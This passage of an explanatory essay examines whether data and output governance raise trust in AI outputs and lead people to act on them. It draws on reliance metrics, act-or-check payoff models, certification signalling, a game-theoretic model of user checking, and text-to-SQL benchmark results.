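# Whether trust in AI outputs leads people to act on them, and what governance does to that trust

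## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Businesses use AI systems to answer questions about their operations, draft reports and recommend decisions. Much of that output has no effect until a person acts on it, by sending the report, changing a price or calling a customer. Because AI systems make mistakes, companies set rules and controls, known in the industry as governance, for who may use which data, how staff test a system before release and who reviews its output. Software companies often argue that, besides preventing errors, governance makes people trust AI output, and that people who trust the output act on it.

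Kim Huffman made the full argument in *Why companies should use AI to influence entire workflows* (World Economic Forum, June 2026). The article starts from the premise that an AI system running on fragmented or unreliable data only reaches the wrong answer faster. Huffman's remedy is a platform that ties the AI to trusted data, company standards and built-in controls. Huffman concludes that such platforms succeed by "building the trust that gives enterprises the confidence to act."

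Two other versions come from data companies. Daniel Hein of Informatica writes that analytics and AI depend on trustworthy data: "Without trust, their value is limited" (*Your AI agents are only as good as your data governance*). Craig Gravina, writing for analytics practitioners in the magazine of INFORMS, their professional society, predicts that leaders who put data trust first will build AI that executives can "confidently rely upon" (*The Trust Gap Threatening AI’s Promise and How to Address It*, 2025).

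All three work for companies that sell what they recommend. The World Economic Forum lists Huffman as chief information officer of Workiva and notes that the article's views are the author's alone. Workiva sells an "audit-ready, AI-powered" platform to finance, risk and audit teams, according to the World Economic Forum's *Workiva* profile. It is also expanding into risk and compliance, according to *Connected data builds trust in AI* (Wilson, 2026), and Huffman's article names risk and compliance teams as one of the clearest proving grounds for such platforms. Informatica sells data-management software, and Gravina is chief technology officer of Semarchy, which also sells it. IBM calls governance "key to building a foundation of trust" in its Institute for Business Value's *The enterprise guide to AI governance*, and offers live demonstrations of its products in *Discover the strength of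 trusted AI*.

These authors' evidence is thin, although their commercial interest doesn't make the argument false. Huffman cites a McKinsey survey in which companies that get more value from AI are also more likely to have governance in place, but well-run companies may simply do both. Huffman's other main figure, from Workiva's own survey, is that 79% of business leaders are prioritising data automation and governance, which measures demand for the product. Gravina describes a healthcare provider that merged its patient records and could then "innovate with confidence", but gives no figures for the accuracy of its AI or the quality of its decisions.

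### Governance in one example

Suppose a sales manager at a broadband company asks an AI assistant which customers are likely to leave in the next three months. The assistant returns forty names. The manager has time for fifteen calls and must decide whom to call.

Data governance is the company's set of rules and controls for the accuracy, meaning, origin and permitted use of its data. Hein's list of its parts applies to this company, which needs one definition of "leave", since the billing department may count a household that moves as a departure while the sales department does not. It also needs a map of how billing, support and contract records relate, rules that catch duplicates and missing dates, policies that every team applies consistently, and a way to trace any figure back to the record it came from.

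Output governance consists of the rules and controls on what the assistant produces and how staff may use it. Before release, analysts might run the assistant on last year's customers and count how many of those it named actually left. After release, they might watch for a drop in accuracy, review a sample of lists by hand, or hire an auditor to certify the system. The company might also forbid some uses, such as withdrawing a discount based on a prediction alone.

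The manager sees almost none of this work and instead gets a governance signal: a certificate, a seal, a "verified data" mark or a stated policy. Source citations can serve the same purpose. SiliconANGLE (2026), whose video studio is a paid media partner of the data company Qlik's conference, described a Qlik assistant that draws on governed data and gives citations "users can trust". A manager who has the time can also check a citation.

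### Four links

The claim has four parts, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Governance improves outputs: cleaner records and better testing make the forty names more accurate.
- Governance raises trust: the manager, aware of the controls, expects the list to be right.
- Trust leads to reliance: the manager calls people on the list in place of the customers the manager would have picked.
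- Reliance improves results: more customers stay.

Proponents tend to treat improving AI models and reassuring people about them as a single effect. The IBM Institute for Business Value, for instance, states in one sentence that monitoring AI models helps organisations build better ones and reassures employees and customers that the information is reliable. One of these effects can occur without the other.

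Suppose the company adds a "verified data" mark to the assistant and changes nothing else. The manager trusts the forty names more, although the list is the same. Honest governance can also raise trust without improving the predictions. Every record may be correct and traceable, making the mark accurate, but the predictions will still be poor if customers are leaving because a rival has just cut its prices, which no company record shows.

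Outputs can also improve without any change in trust. If engineers discover that a tenth of the cancellation dates are wrong and correct them overnight without telling anyone, the list improves but the manager's trust stays the same. Trust might even fall while outputs improve, if the assistant begins to warn that some records are incomplete. In TechRadar's *How can businesses drive value and innovation with trusted AI?*, a senior director at the data vendor Teradata likewise separates accuracy from trust, writing that accurate models often go unused because of "a lack of trust in the output".

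The four links also do not form a single chain. A manager who already follows the list gets better results from a better list, even if trust does not change. More trust helps only when the names the manager newly accepts are better than the ones the manager would have chosen alone.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, taking it from John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation in 2004. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

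Trustworthiness is how well a system performs and behaves, regardless of what anyone believes about it. For the broadband company, it depends largely on how many of the named customers actually leave. According to *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, partly because a user's expertise and personality also matter. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adopts Lee and See's account, in which people misuse a system when trust exceeds trustworthiness and neglect a useful one when trust falls short.

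Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can record it without asking people how they feel. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, describes one measure, the "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the AI's that the person closes after seeing the AI's estimate. If the manager first puts a customer's chance of leaving at 10%, the assistant puts it at 50% and the manager settles on 30%, the weight is one half.

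People can rely on a system they don't trust, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". For example, a manager who doubts the list but has no time to make another will still work down it. Trust doesn't guarantee reliance either, since a manager who trusts the assistant may skip a name after a friendly chat with that customer the day before. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

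Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and using one's own judgment when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's stated trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether they rely on AI appropriately.

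How often a person follows an AI is also a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues take an AI that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it seven times. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If all three overrides fall on correct recommendations, only four are. The same framework also supports the vendors' best argument, which is that a person who cannot tell good advice from bad should expect to do better by following more of it, as long as the AI beats chance. However, that person should never expect to do better than the AI would alone.

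### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate good reliance from bad. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. The researchers set aside the cases where person and AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI at all. From the disagreements they calculate:

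- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take this approach.

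Suppose a user and an AI make opposite predictions about whether each of 100 customers will leave. One of the two must be right about each customer, and the AI is right about 60 and the user about 40.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | 54 | 48 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | 32 | 10 |
| Total switches | 86 | 58 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 80% |
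| Relative self-reliance | 20% | 75% |
| Final answers right | 54 + 8 = 62 | 48 + 30 = 78 |

User A relies on the AI far more than User B but gets fewer right answers. Following the AI every time would have produced 60 right answers, so User A's own judgment adds two, compared with eighteen for User B. A company that tracked only how often staff accept the assistant's answers would wrongly conclude that User A was using it better.

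Suppose a "verified data" mark leads User B to behave like User A. In every 100 disagreements, User B now accepts the AI's answer 86 times instead of 58 and ends up with 62 correct answers instead of 78. Better data could make up this loss, but at User A's rates of switching, the AI would need to be right in about 83 of the 100 disagreements instead of 60.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person and AI together outperform either alone. Both users meet this standard, since 62 and 78 each exceed 60, which is a reason to look at the two rates as well as whether they meet it.

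Experiments show that the two rates can move separately, though those described here varied explanations of the AI's advice, not governance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, choosing the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

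In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25% compared with no explanation. A single combined score can hide this tradeoff, because following the AI more often is enough to raise the score whenever the AI is right more often than it is wrong. In the two comparisons of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but people were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. When the AI was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

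All these measures require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust to decisions where no such answer exists or where the goals are unsettled. They accept calibration for well-defined problems and don't dismiss trust itself. The sales manager's problem is only partly well defined. If the manager calls a customer who then stays, the call may have worked or the prediction may have been wrong, and the records won't show which. Knowing who will leave also doesn't settle whom to call, because some customers will leave whatever they are offered. The manager could therefore follow an accurate list and still waste most of the fifteen calls.

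Different kinds of study address different links in the claim. Theoretical models can show when a person should act on governed output, given the harm errors do and the effort checking takes, but not whether people do. Tests that give an AI system governed and ungoverned data measure output quality but don't involve users. Randomised experiments can show that a seal or data-quality label causes people to trust or follow an AI more and, where the researchers know the right answers, whether the added trust or reliance was warranted. But these experiments can be unrealistic. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Records from workplaces and conversations show what people do when the outcome affects them, but usually not whether the output was right. Surveys measure attitudes and what people say they do. One example is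 Informatica's *CDO Insights 2026* (2026), a poll of 600 data leaders that is the source of the "trust paradox" EM360Tech describes, in which employees are confident and leaders are cautious. Case reports can establish that someone acted on wrong output and what the consequences were, but not how often that happens.

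## Theory: when governance should lead people to act

A person who receives an AI output can ignore it, act on it without checking, or check it first and act only if it is right. The best choice depends on how often the output is right, how much harm an error does, and how much effort a check takes.

### To act or to check

Suppose the broadband company's assistant recommends expensive retention offers, one customer at a time. The company gains 100 if it acts on a correct recommendation and loses 400 if it acts on a wrong one. Ignoring any recommendation neither gains nor loses anything. A check costs 10 in staff time and catches every error. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is correct.

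- Acting unchecked is worth 100p − 400(1 − p), which simplifies to 500p − 400.
- Checking first is worth 100p − 10, because the manager acts on the right recommendations, drops the wrong ones and pays for the check every time.

Acting on a recommendation without checking it is better than ignoring it only when p, the probability that the recommendation is right, is above 0.8. It is better than checking first only when p is above 0.975. A check reduces the payoff by 10 but avoids an expected loss of 400(1 − p), so checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of recommendations are wrong.

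Now suppose a data governance programme raises p from 0.90 to 0.94. The manager used to check every recommendation, which was worth 80, and would get 84 by continuing to check. But the programme also puts a "verified data" mark on the assistant, which leads the manager to believe that p is 0.98. If p were 0.98, checking would not be worth the time, so the manager stops. Acting without checking is worth only 70 at the true p of 0.94. The company has better data but is worse off than before, because the manager used to catch the 100 errors in every thousand recommendations and now acts on the 60 that remain.

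If p had really been 0.98, acting without checking would have been worth 90 and checking would have been worth 88, so dropping the check would have gained 2. Dropping it at 0.94 loses 14. The company would do better without checks than it did before the programme only if p exceeded 0.96.

The vendors' argument works best when checking is expensive. If verifying a recommendation costs 100 or more, checking is never worthwhile, and the manager should act when p is above 0.8 and otherwise ignore the assistant. Suppose governance raises p from 0.75 to 0.94. A manager who hears about the improvement and believes it gets 70, while one who doesn't hear about it keeps ignoring the assistant and gets nothing. In this case, the company benefits from its better data only if trust rises.

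The calculation assumes that the manager knows the costs, cares only about the average result, and faces the same p for every recommendation. It also assumes a perfect check. If the check catches only half the errors, the values per recommendation become:

| | p = 0.90 | p = 0.94 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Check that catches every error | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Check that catches half the errors | 60 | 72 | 84 |

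With the weaker check, the manager should stop checking at 0.95 instead of 0.975, and false confidence does much less damage. The company goes from 60 to 70 when the manager stops checking, close to the 72 it could have had. Overtrust therefore does the most damage where people were good at catching errors.

If some recommendations are more reliable than others, governance can also help by showing managers which ones to check. Suppose p is 0.99 for half the recommendations and 0.89 for the other half, so the average is still 0.94. A manager who can tell the two halves apart acts on the first without checking and checks the second. This gives an average of 87, compared with 84 for checking everything. A warning on records with missing dates would make this possible, but a mark that applies to the whole assistant would not.

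Simulated readers in *PA-User* (2026) have the same three options. They accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. Stakes range from 0 to 1, with medicine at 0.95, finance at 0.85 and everyday explanations at 0.20. When all stakes are zero, the readers accept everything.

Checking too much is also a mistake, since a check has value only if its result could change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a source before relying on it, and skipping the test was the better choice in 32. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it. This illustrates the principle, but a study of AI models doesn't show how often people check too much.

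### When the company bears the loss and the worker does the checking

So far the manager has weighed costs as the company would. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In their model, a worker can do a task without AI, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The worker weighs personal rewards against personal effort, while the employer usually has more at stake in the result.

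In the retention offer example, suppose an error costs the company 400 but costs the manager only 120, in lost bonus and embarrassment. The manager will check only while 120(1 − p) is more than 10, or until p passes about 0.917. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.94 now ends the checking, and the company's result again falls from 80 to 70, even though the manager's trust is perfectly calibrated to the assistant's accuracy.

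Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a more capable AI can reduce the value of a worker's output to the employer if the worker is poor at detecting errors, because it tempts that worker to delegate without checking. A small difference in skill can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Overestimating the AI leads more workers to delegate too much, while underestimating it leads more to work by hand, which limits both the gains and the losses. Trials would have to test whether real workers become less careful as AI improves.

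One remedy in the model is to reward checks that the company can observe. A bonus of 5 for each documented check would cut the manager's cost of checking to 5, less than the 7.2 that a check saves the manager on average when p is 0.94. The company would get 79 after paying the bonus, instead of 70, provided that staff actually do the checks they document.

Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an employer could fit the model to its own records. Working alone, the clinician matched expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the labels in fewer cases, 39.5%. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. This example illustrates the mechanism, but data from one clinician can't show how common it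 is.

### When a governance signal carries information

Staff rarely know p, so they infer it partly from certificates, seals and policies. Signalling theory describes when such an inference is sound. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence considered an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability when hiring. Education can reveal ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able applicants need more money or effort to obtain it.

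The same condition applies to AI certificates. Suppose a certificate brings a vendor 50 in extra sales. Passing the audit costs the vendor of a reliable system 20, but it costs the vendor of an unreliable one 80 because the system needs repairs first. Only the vendor of the reliable system will apply. If the auditor asks only for a written policy, which either vendor can produce for 20, both will apply, and buyers can't tell from the certificate which system is reliable. Raising the fee equally for both vendors doesn't fix this. A "verified data" mark that a company can attach to its own product at no cost is even weaker, since buyers can rely only on the company's reputation.

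A certificate should raise a buyer's trust in an AI assistant only if reliable assistants are more likely to have one than unreliable assistants. Suppose half of all assistants are reliable. If 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones have a certificate, a certified assistant has a 90% chance of being reliable. If 90% of both groups have one, the chance stays at 50%. If unreliable vendors are more eager to get certified, so that 90% of their assistants have a certificate compared with 60% of the reliable ones, the chance falls to 40%, and the certificate should lower buyers' trust.

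Something like that last case happened with privacy seals on websites. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, gives the rates as 5.4% and 2.5% in a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a site-testing service on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Edelman (2006) partly blamed incentives, since certifiers earn a fee for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman's finding and TRUSTe's reply could both be true, because a process can reject some applicants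 and improve the rest while still attracting a worse group than average.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI buyers can't distinguish companies that take responsibility seriously from those that only claim to, because both use the same marketing language. The result is what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every claim equally and careful companies can't charge more for their care. The paper argues that voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses hands that information to regulators, litigants and competitors, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that risk.

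As a remedy, the paper proposes independent certification based on outcomes. It compares ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The proposed certifier would examine systems in actual use, publish comparable results, and award higher tiers for stronger evidence of benefit. The proposal is sound in signalling terms, because the maker of a bad system should find it harder to achieve good outcomes than to produce the right paperwork.

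Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge the main practical objection, that buyers may not care enough about the certificate because price, convenience, speed and brand drive many purchases. They answer that it should be built into purchasing rules and the decisions of insurers and investors. Their precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary data-security audit that became close to compulsory once large customers began demanding it. SOC 2 shows how a certificate can spread, but not that it would stay informative. If every vendor needs the certificate, bad vendors will apply too, so its value would depend on how strictly the certifier rejects them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that industry could capture certifiers and call for independent oversight.

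Insurance changes the incentives more directly. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that it makes "safety-washing" less attractive, because insurers price risk. A certifier collects its fee whether or not the system later fails, but an insurer has to pay claims if it does. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that insurers struggle to assess opaque systems, and that one fault in a widely used AI model could cause failures across many industries at once.

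### From signal to belief

Even an informative certificate helps only if the user draws the right conclusion from it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this step in their trustworthiness assessment model. Users can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they form a perception of it from cues, such as test results, the look of the interface, a colleague's opinion or a certification label. Four conditions determine how accurate the perception is:

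- Relevance: the cue has to reflect how trustworthy the system actually is.
- Availability: the user has to have access to it.
- Detection: the user has to notice it.
- Utilisation: the user has to interpret it correctly and give it the right weight.

A "verified data" mark on the assistant's front page easily meets the availability and detection conditions. Its relevance is limited because correct records don't guarantee correct predictions. A manager who reads the mark as a promise of accurate predictions has misinterpreted it. A test on last year's customers would be more relevant, but the company may leave the results in a technical report that the manager never opens. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns designers about prominent but irrelevant cues, which sway users without reflecting the qualities that make a system trustworthy.

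Schlicker and colleagues call certificates secondary cues, because they pass on someone else's assessment, made to that person's standards. An auditor may certify the assistant for privacy and fairness while the manager wants to know whether it predicts departures well. Standards also differ between users. A novice may reasonably accept a system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better alone should not. Nor does a certificate settle whether to act on a particular output. If the documentation reports a 5% error rate, the user still has to judge whether this recommendation is one of the errors. The trustworthiness assessment model is conceptual, and its creators built it from earlier research and did not test it in this paper.

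A perception can also be accurate by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts an AI because its interface looks polished. Well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But making the model worse would not change the interface or the user's trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

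The difference matters when a system changes. Suppose p is 0.98 and the "verified data" mark leads the manager to believe it is 0.98. The manager acts without checking and the company gets 90. Then a rival cuts its prices, the assistant's predictions get worse and p falls to 0.94. The records are still correct, so the mark stays and the manager still doesn't check. The company now gets 70. The manager's trust would have fallen too if it had depended on a monthly accuracy figure.

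Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition into a test in which an experimenter measures users' trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. The test suits governance signals because the experimenter can hold the signal constant while varying the system behind it. Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust is always in something specific, which they call a contract. A user may be warranted in trusting the accuracy of a system's records but not of its predictions. In their account, trust based on an audit is trust in the evaluation scheme, so the audit's test cases have to resemble the cases the user will face.

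Whether users ask what a certificate covers depends on how much thought they give it. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) apply the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, people either weigh an argument carefully (the central route) or respond to simple cues with little effort (the peripheral route). A manager on the central route might read the certificate, see that it covers only the customer records and keep checking predictions. On the peripheral route, the manager sees the badge and feels reassured.

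The peripheral route can be reasonable, because few users could evaluate a technical audit, and if only good systems can get a certificate, relying on the badge saves effort at little risk. It is dangerous to rely on the badge when the certificate is easy to get or covers something other than what the user relies on it for. Tausch and colleagues also describe one possible explanation for the mixed results of experiments with seals, a proposed "trust tipping point" above which labels add no further trust. If it exists, labels increase trust most in systems people would otherwise doubt, which helps if the doubt was mistaken. But if p is only 0.7, a manager who acts without checking loses an average of 50 on each recommendation they would otherwise have ignored.

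### When checking also disciplines developers

In the act-or-check calculation, the manager's choice does not affect p. Over time it might, because a developer whose customers never check has less reason to pay for quality. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. The paper defines trust as a behaviour, checking less often, rather than as an attitude.

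The game has two populations, users and developers, who meet in pairs for repeated rounds. Developers supply either safe or unsafe systems. Users follow one of five strategies:

- Always adopt the system and never check.
- Never adopt it.
- Check every round and keep using the system only if it was safe last time.
- Do the same until the system has been safe for several rounds in a row, then adopt and check only occasionally.
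- Do the same until the system has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then refuse it and check only occasionally.

In the main simulations, a user and a developer play ten rounds. The user gains 4 a round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 whenever the user adopts, and safety costs 0.5. Regulation appears only as a fine for unsafe systems, set at 0.1 in several simulations.

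When users check, developers have a reason to make their systems safe. In this example, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but a user who checks every round leaves after the first, which cuts the developer's average to 0.39 a round. If every user follows one of those two strategies, safety is more profitable once more than about 11% of them check. Users still have a reason to leave the checking to others, since checking lowers their own payoff and a safe system is just as safe for those who don't check.

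Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that nobody adopts | Unsafe AI does users net harm |
| Unsafe systems in wide use | Unsafe AI still benefits users somewhat, and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Safe systems in wide use | The fine is larger than the cost of safety |

The conditions for the first and third outcomes can hold at once, so a large fine makes the good outcome stable but doesn't guarantee that the market reaches it. Which outcome it reaches partly depends on users who check. With the fine at 0.1, well below the cost of safety, low-cost checking still kept developers safe in the simulations. When a check cost 0.5, the market cycled between safe and unsafe periods. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems and users then abandoned them. In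 a separate simulation, where users and developers learned by trial and error, cooperation was more robust but collapsed when a check cost 2. A fine of 1, twice the cost of safety, led most users to adopt without checking, which is reasonable when the penalty keeps developers safe.

This gives companies a reason to favor governance that lowers the cost of checking, through documentation, accessible audits or links to source records. The same is true on a smaller scale in the retention offers example. Halving the cost of a check from 10 to 5 is worth 5 per recommendation to a manager who checks everything, while raising p from 0.90 to 0.94 is worth only 4.

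The model assumes that all users face the same costs, any user can meet any developer, and checks reveal whether a system is safe. The regulator isn't a player in the game, and it fines the developer every time someone adopts an unsafe system, which no real regulator could do. Each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout its ten rounds with a user, so the model excludes a vendor that supplies safe systems until its customers stop checking and then supplies unsafe ones.

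## System tests: whether governed data makes AI answers more accurate

An assistant can give a wrong answer from correct records. When the sales manager at the broadband company asks how many customers left last quarter, the answer can fail in four places:

- The data: some cancellation dates are wrong.
- Retrieval: the assistant searches the billing records and misses cancellations that the support team logged.
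- Reading the question: it counts households that moved, which the sales department doesn't treat as leaving.
- Reasoning: it has the right records and the right meaning, but counts a customer with two contracts twice.

Data governance acts mainly on the first. It helps with the others only where it supplies agreed definitions or a map of the records.

Suppose the assistant always reads the question correctly, and retrieval and reasoning each succeed 95% of the time. If the data behind an answer is correct 90% of the time, about 81% of answers are right (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95). Raising data correctness to 99% raises that to about 89%, and perfect data would raise it only to about 90%. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that any one of them makes the answer wrong.

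If the assistant reads only 80% of questions the way the company means them, accuracy starts at 65%. Cleaning the data until it is 99% correct raises accuracy to 71%, while adding definitions that let the assistant read 95% of questions correctly raises it to 77%. Which kind of governance helps more depends on where the assistant is failing.

### Agreed definitions

Most business records are stored in databases that people query in a language called SQL, and AI systems can now write the queries. A semantic layer maps business terms such as "revenue" to the tables and formulas that produce them. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), an AI with a semantic layer only has to match the question to a governed model of the business, rather than translate arbitrary language into SQL. A knowledge graph does a similar job by representing records as linked concepts, such as a claim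 and the policy it falls under.

In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) ran the test that later ones build on. They asked GPT-4 to answer 43 questions about an insurance database. It got 16.7% right when it wrote SQL from a description of the tables and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right without the graph and more than a third with it. All three worked at data.world, whose platform ran the test, and they concluded that companies should invest in knowledge graphs. Their scores are now out of date because models have become much better at writing SQL.

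The software company dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, reran 11 of the questions on two models from early 2026, 20 times each. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, report that both models got 64.5% right when they wrote SQL directly and 72.7% when they used the semantic layer. In 2023, GPT-4 got 32.7% right writing SQL directly.

The eight-point gap understates the difference, because the two methods fail differently. With the layer, the models correctly answered the eight of 11 questions it covered every time, and the other three produced an error message. Without the layer, a failure typically looked like a plausible number. Using the gain of 100 and loss of 400 from the retention-offer example, acting on the answers without checking them would gain about 73 per question with the layer, since nobody acts on an error message. Without the layer, it would lose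 about 78 per question if every failure was a plausible wrong number.

Ganz and Perigaud then had an AI reorganise the data, adding three tables so that the layer covered all 11 questions. The two models scored 98.2% and 100% with the layer, and 90.0% and 84.1% without it. Reorganising the data therefore added 20 to 25 points, and the layer added another 8 to 16. Because the new tables were made for these 11 questions, the near-perfect scores show what is possible when someone has anticipated the questions. The test is also now too easy to separate good systems. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 from a rival vendor's system that profiles the database automatically and needs no hand-built definitions.

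A harder test comes from Cube, another seller of semantic layers. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) put 99 questions about a retail database to three models current that spring. Each model answered the questions once from the table descriptions alone and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters, in which an analyst had recorded the company's measures and conventions.

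| Model | Tables only | With definitions | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains came from facts in the document that no table description contains. The inventory table holds a new stock count for each day, and models without the document often added the daily counts together, giving totals roughly a thousand times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today, though the data ended in 2009. These queries ran without error messages, so neither the model nor the user had any sign of a problem.

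The size of the gain depends on the choice of questions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included ones that require knowing unstated conventions, and a model that hasn't been given the convention can only guess. The analyst who wrote the document had seen the dataset but not the final questions. Another AI model graded the answers in both conditions, so any grading bias probably affected them equally. About 30% of answers were still wrong with the document, mostly those involving complicated queries or statistics it didn't define, such as percentiles.

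Definitions may add little when table names are already clear. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc describes a test by Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck, in which leading models got 94–95% right on a public set of 500 questions using only the table descriptions. Matson concluded that well-named tables are themselves the semantic layer. axiussdc accepts this but doubts that the result carries over to large companies, whose databases are rarely so tidy. High scores with a semantic layer need similar caution. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% on 547 business-style tasks, but identifies maintaining the layer's quality without fitting it to the test as the main remaining challenge.

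### Definitions compared with enforced rules

A company can give an AI its definitions and rely on the AI to apply them, or it can have software reject any query that breaks the rules. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety records. Under the access rules, an analyst at a carmaker could see only that carmaker's complaints.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered 65% of questions correctly from the table descriptions and 68% with definitions added. It got 100% when it also received the access rule and the approved ways to combine tables, and software checked each query and sent faulty ones back. Adding only the definitions stopped the model from leaving out required filters, which it had done on 73% of questions. But it still broke the access rule on 33%, which probably explains why definitions raised accuracy so little here, since a query that covers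 the wrong carmakers returns the wrong number.

The comparison favours enforcement, because Pillai never gave the other systems the access rule and they could follow it only by luck. It does show that software can reliably enforce a rule once someone has written it down. In a second set of 40 questions, designed to be difficult, the full system prevented every access violation on all four models tested. Its effect on accuracy varied much more:

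| Model | Average of the two systems without definitions | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% |

Even with the full system, Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change", a measure the rules didn't define, in all three runs.

### Legal research tools

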